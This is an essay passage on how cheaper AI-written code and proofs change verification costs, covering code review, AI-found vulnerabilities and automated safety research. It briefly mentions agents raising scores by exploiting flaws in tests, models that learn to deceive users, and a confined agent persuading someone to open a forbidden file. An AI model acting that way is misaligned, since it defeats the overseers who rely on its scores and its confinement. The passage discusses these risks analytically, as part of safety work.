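The cost multiplier also changes. In the earlier example, a project spent $6 million on building and $4 million on verification, and certification added $5 million of verification, for a multiplier of 1.5. If building costs fall by 90% and verification costs by half, the ordinary project costs $2.6 million and the certified one $5.1 million, so the multiplier rises to almost 2. Certification could then look like a heavier burden even though its added cost has halved to $2.5 million. If building costs instead fall by half and verification costs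 by 90%, the multiplier drops to about 1.15.

The evidence on whether AI will make verification cheaper is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This suggests that quality held up, but the same share of twice as many changes is twice as many reversals. If every change needs the same amount of human review, the reviewing work has doubled too. Reversals are also a crude measure for safety-critical software, where a serious fault may stay hidden for years.

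AI models are also finding security flaws faster than people can confirm and fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source projects, and it knew of fixes for only 629, or 12%. In an earlier update, Anthropic said one of its models had found what it estimated were 6,202 serious flaws. People, mostly at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that about 91% of those were real.

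Cryptography is a counterexample. In slides from Lean (2026), Son Ho of Microsoft's SymCrypt team, which is rewriting the company's core encryption library, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." That is plausible for encryption code because it has an exact mathematical specification and changes slowly, but most software has neither advantage.

I expect verification's share to rise for most software, because AI can write code from a vague request but can't prove anything without a precise specification. Companies may also buy more verification once it is cheap. A company that verified four times as much code at half the price per line would spend twice as much on verification as before. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, thinks that if writing programs becomes very fast, all future gains will come from making sure they are correct.

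### Automated safety research

AI can do some safety research at AI companies too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

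Each of these failures was measurable, so the agents had a score to improve, much as a model writing a proof has a checker to test it. It is less clear whether the methods would work on frontier models or on failures that nobody knows how to measure. An agent can also raise its score by exploiting flaws in the test, so someone has to check that the failure has really become rarer.

Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's margin over chance was a little over a third of the human margin.

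Even that score may overstate the model's ability. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would score about 60% or better roughly one time in 25, and this model was the best of several. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it. A low score is a poor reason to let a model decide how to spend a safety budget, though it doesn't prove that the model's choices are bad, since experts also disagree with each other about research.

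If AI can produce research ideas much faster than people can judge them, expert judgement will take up a growing share of the work, as code review does in software. The hypothetical budget for checking one model release was $250 million for staff and $290 million for compute. If AI did the staff's work at a tenth of the price, the total would fall from $540 million to $315 million, and 92% of that would be compute. Even free labour would cut the original total by less than half, because running the tests would still require the same spending on compute.

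#### Why a proof about code isn't a proof about a model

Cheap proofs can't replace most of those tests. An AI model runs on ordinary software that multiplies its inputs by its weights, and Claude could perhaps prove that this software does the arithmetic correctly. The same proof would hold for an honest model and one that had learned to deceive its users, because both can run on the same code. They differ in their weights, and nobody has a specification of good behaviour to check the weights against.

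Proofs are more useful for the software around a model. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two secret networks while preventing information from passing between them. It contains several copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of unverified code. Klein assumes these will "do anything in their power to subvert the system". The design relies on seL4 to confine them and on one trusted program of about 2,000 lines to manage the connections. At Klein's $350 a line, verifying that program would cost about $700,000, compared with $350 million for a single copy of Linux, which it may not be possible to verify.

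An AI developer could confine an agent in a similar way, with verified software that controls which files and networks the agent can reach. AI-written proofs would make this much cheaper than it was for seL4's developers. But the agent would still have to communicate with its users, and a proof that it can't open a forbidden file doesn't stop it from persuading someone to open the file for it.
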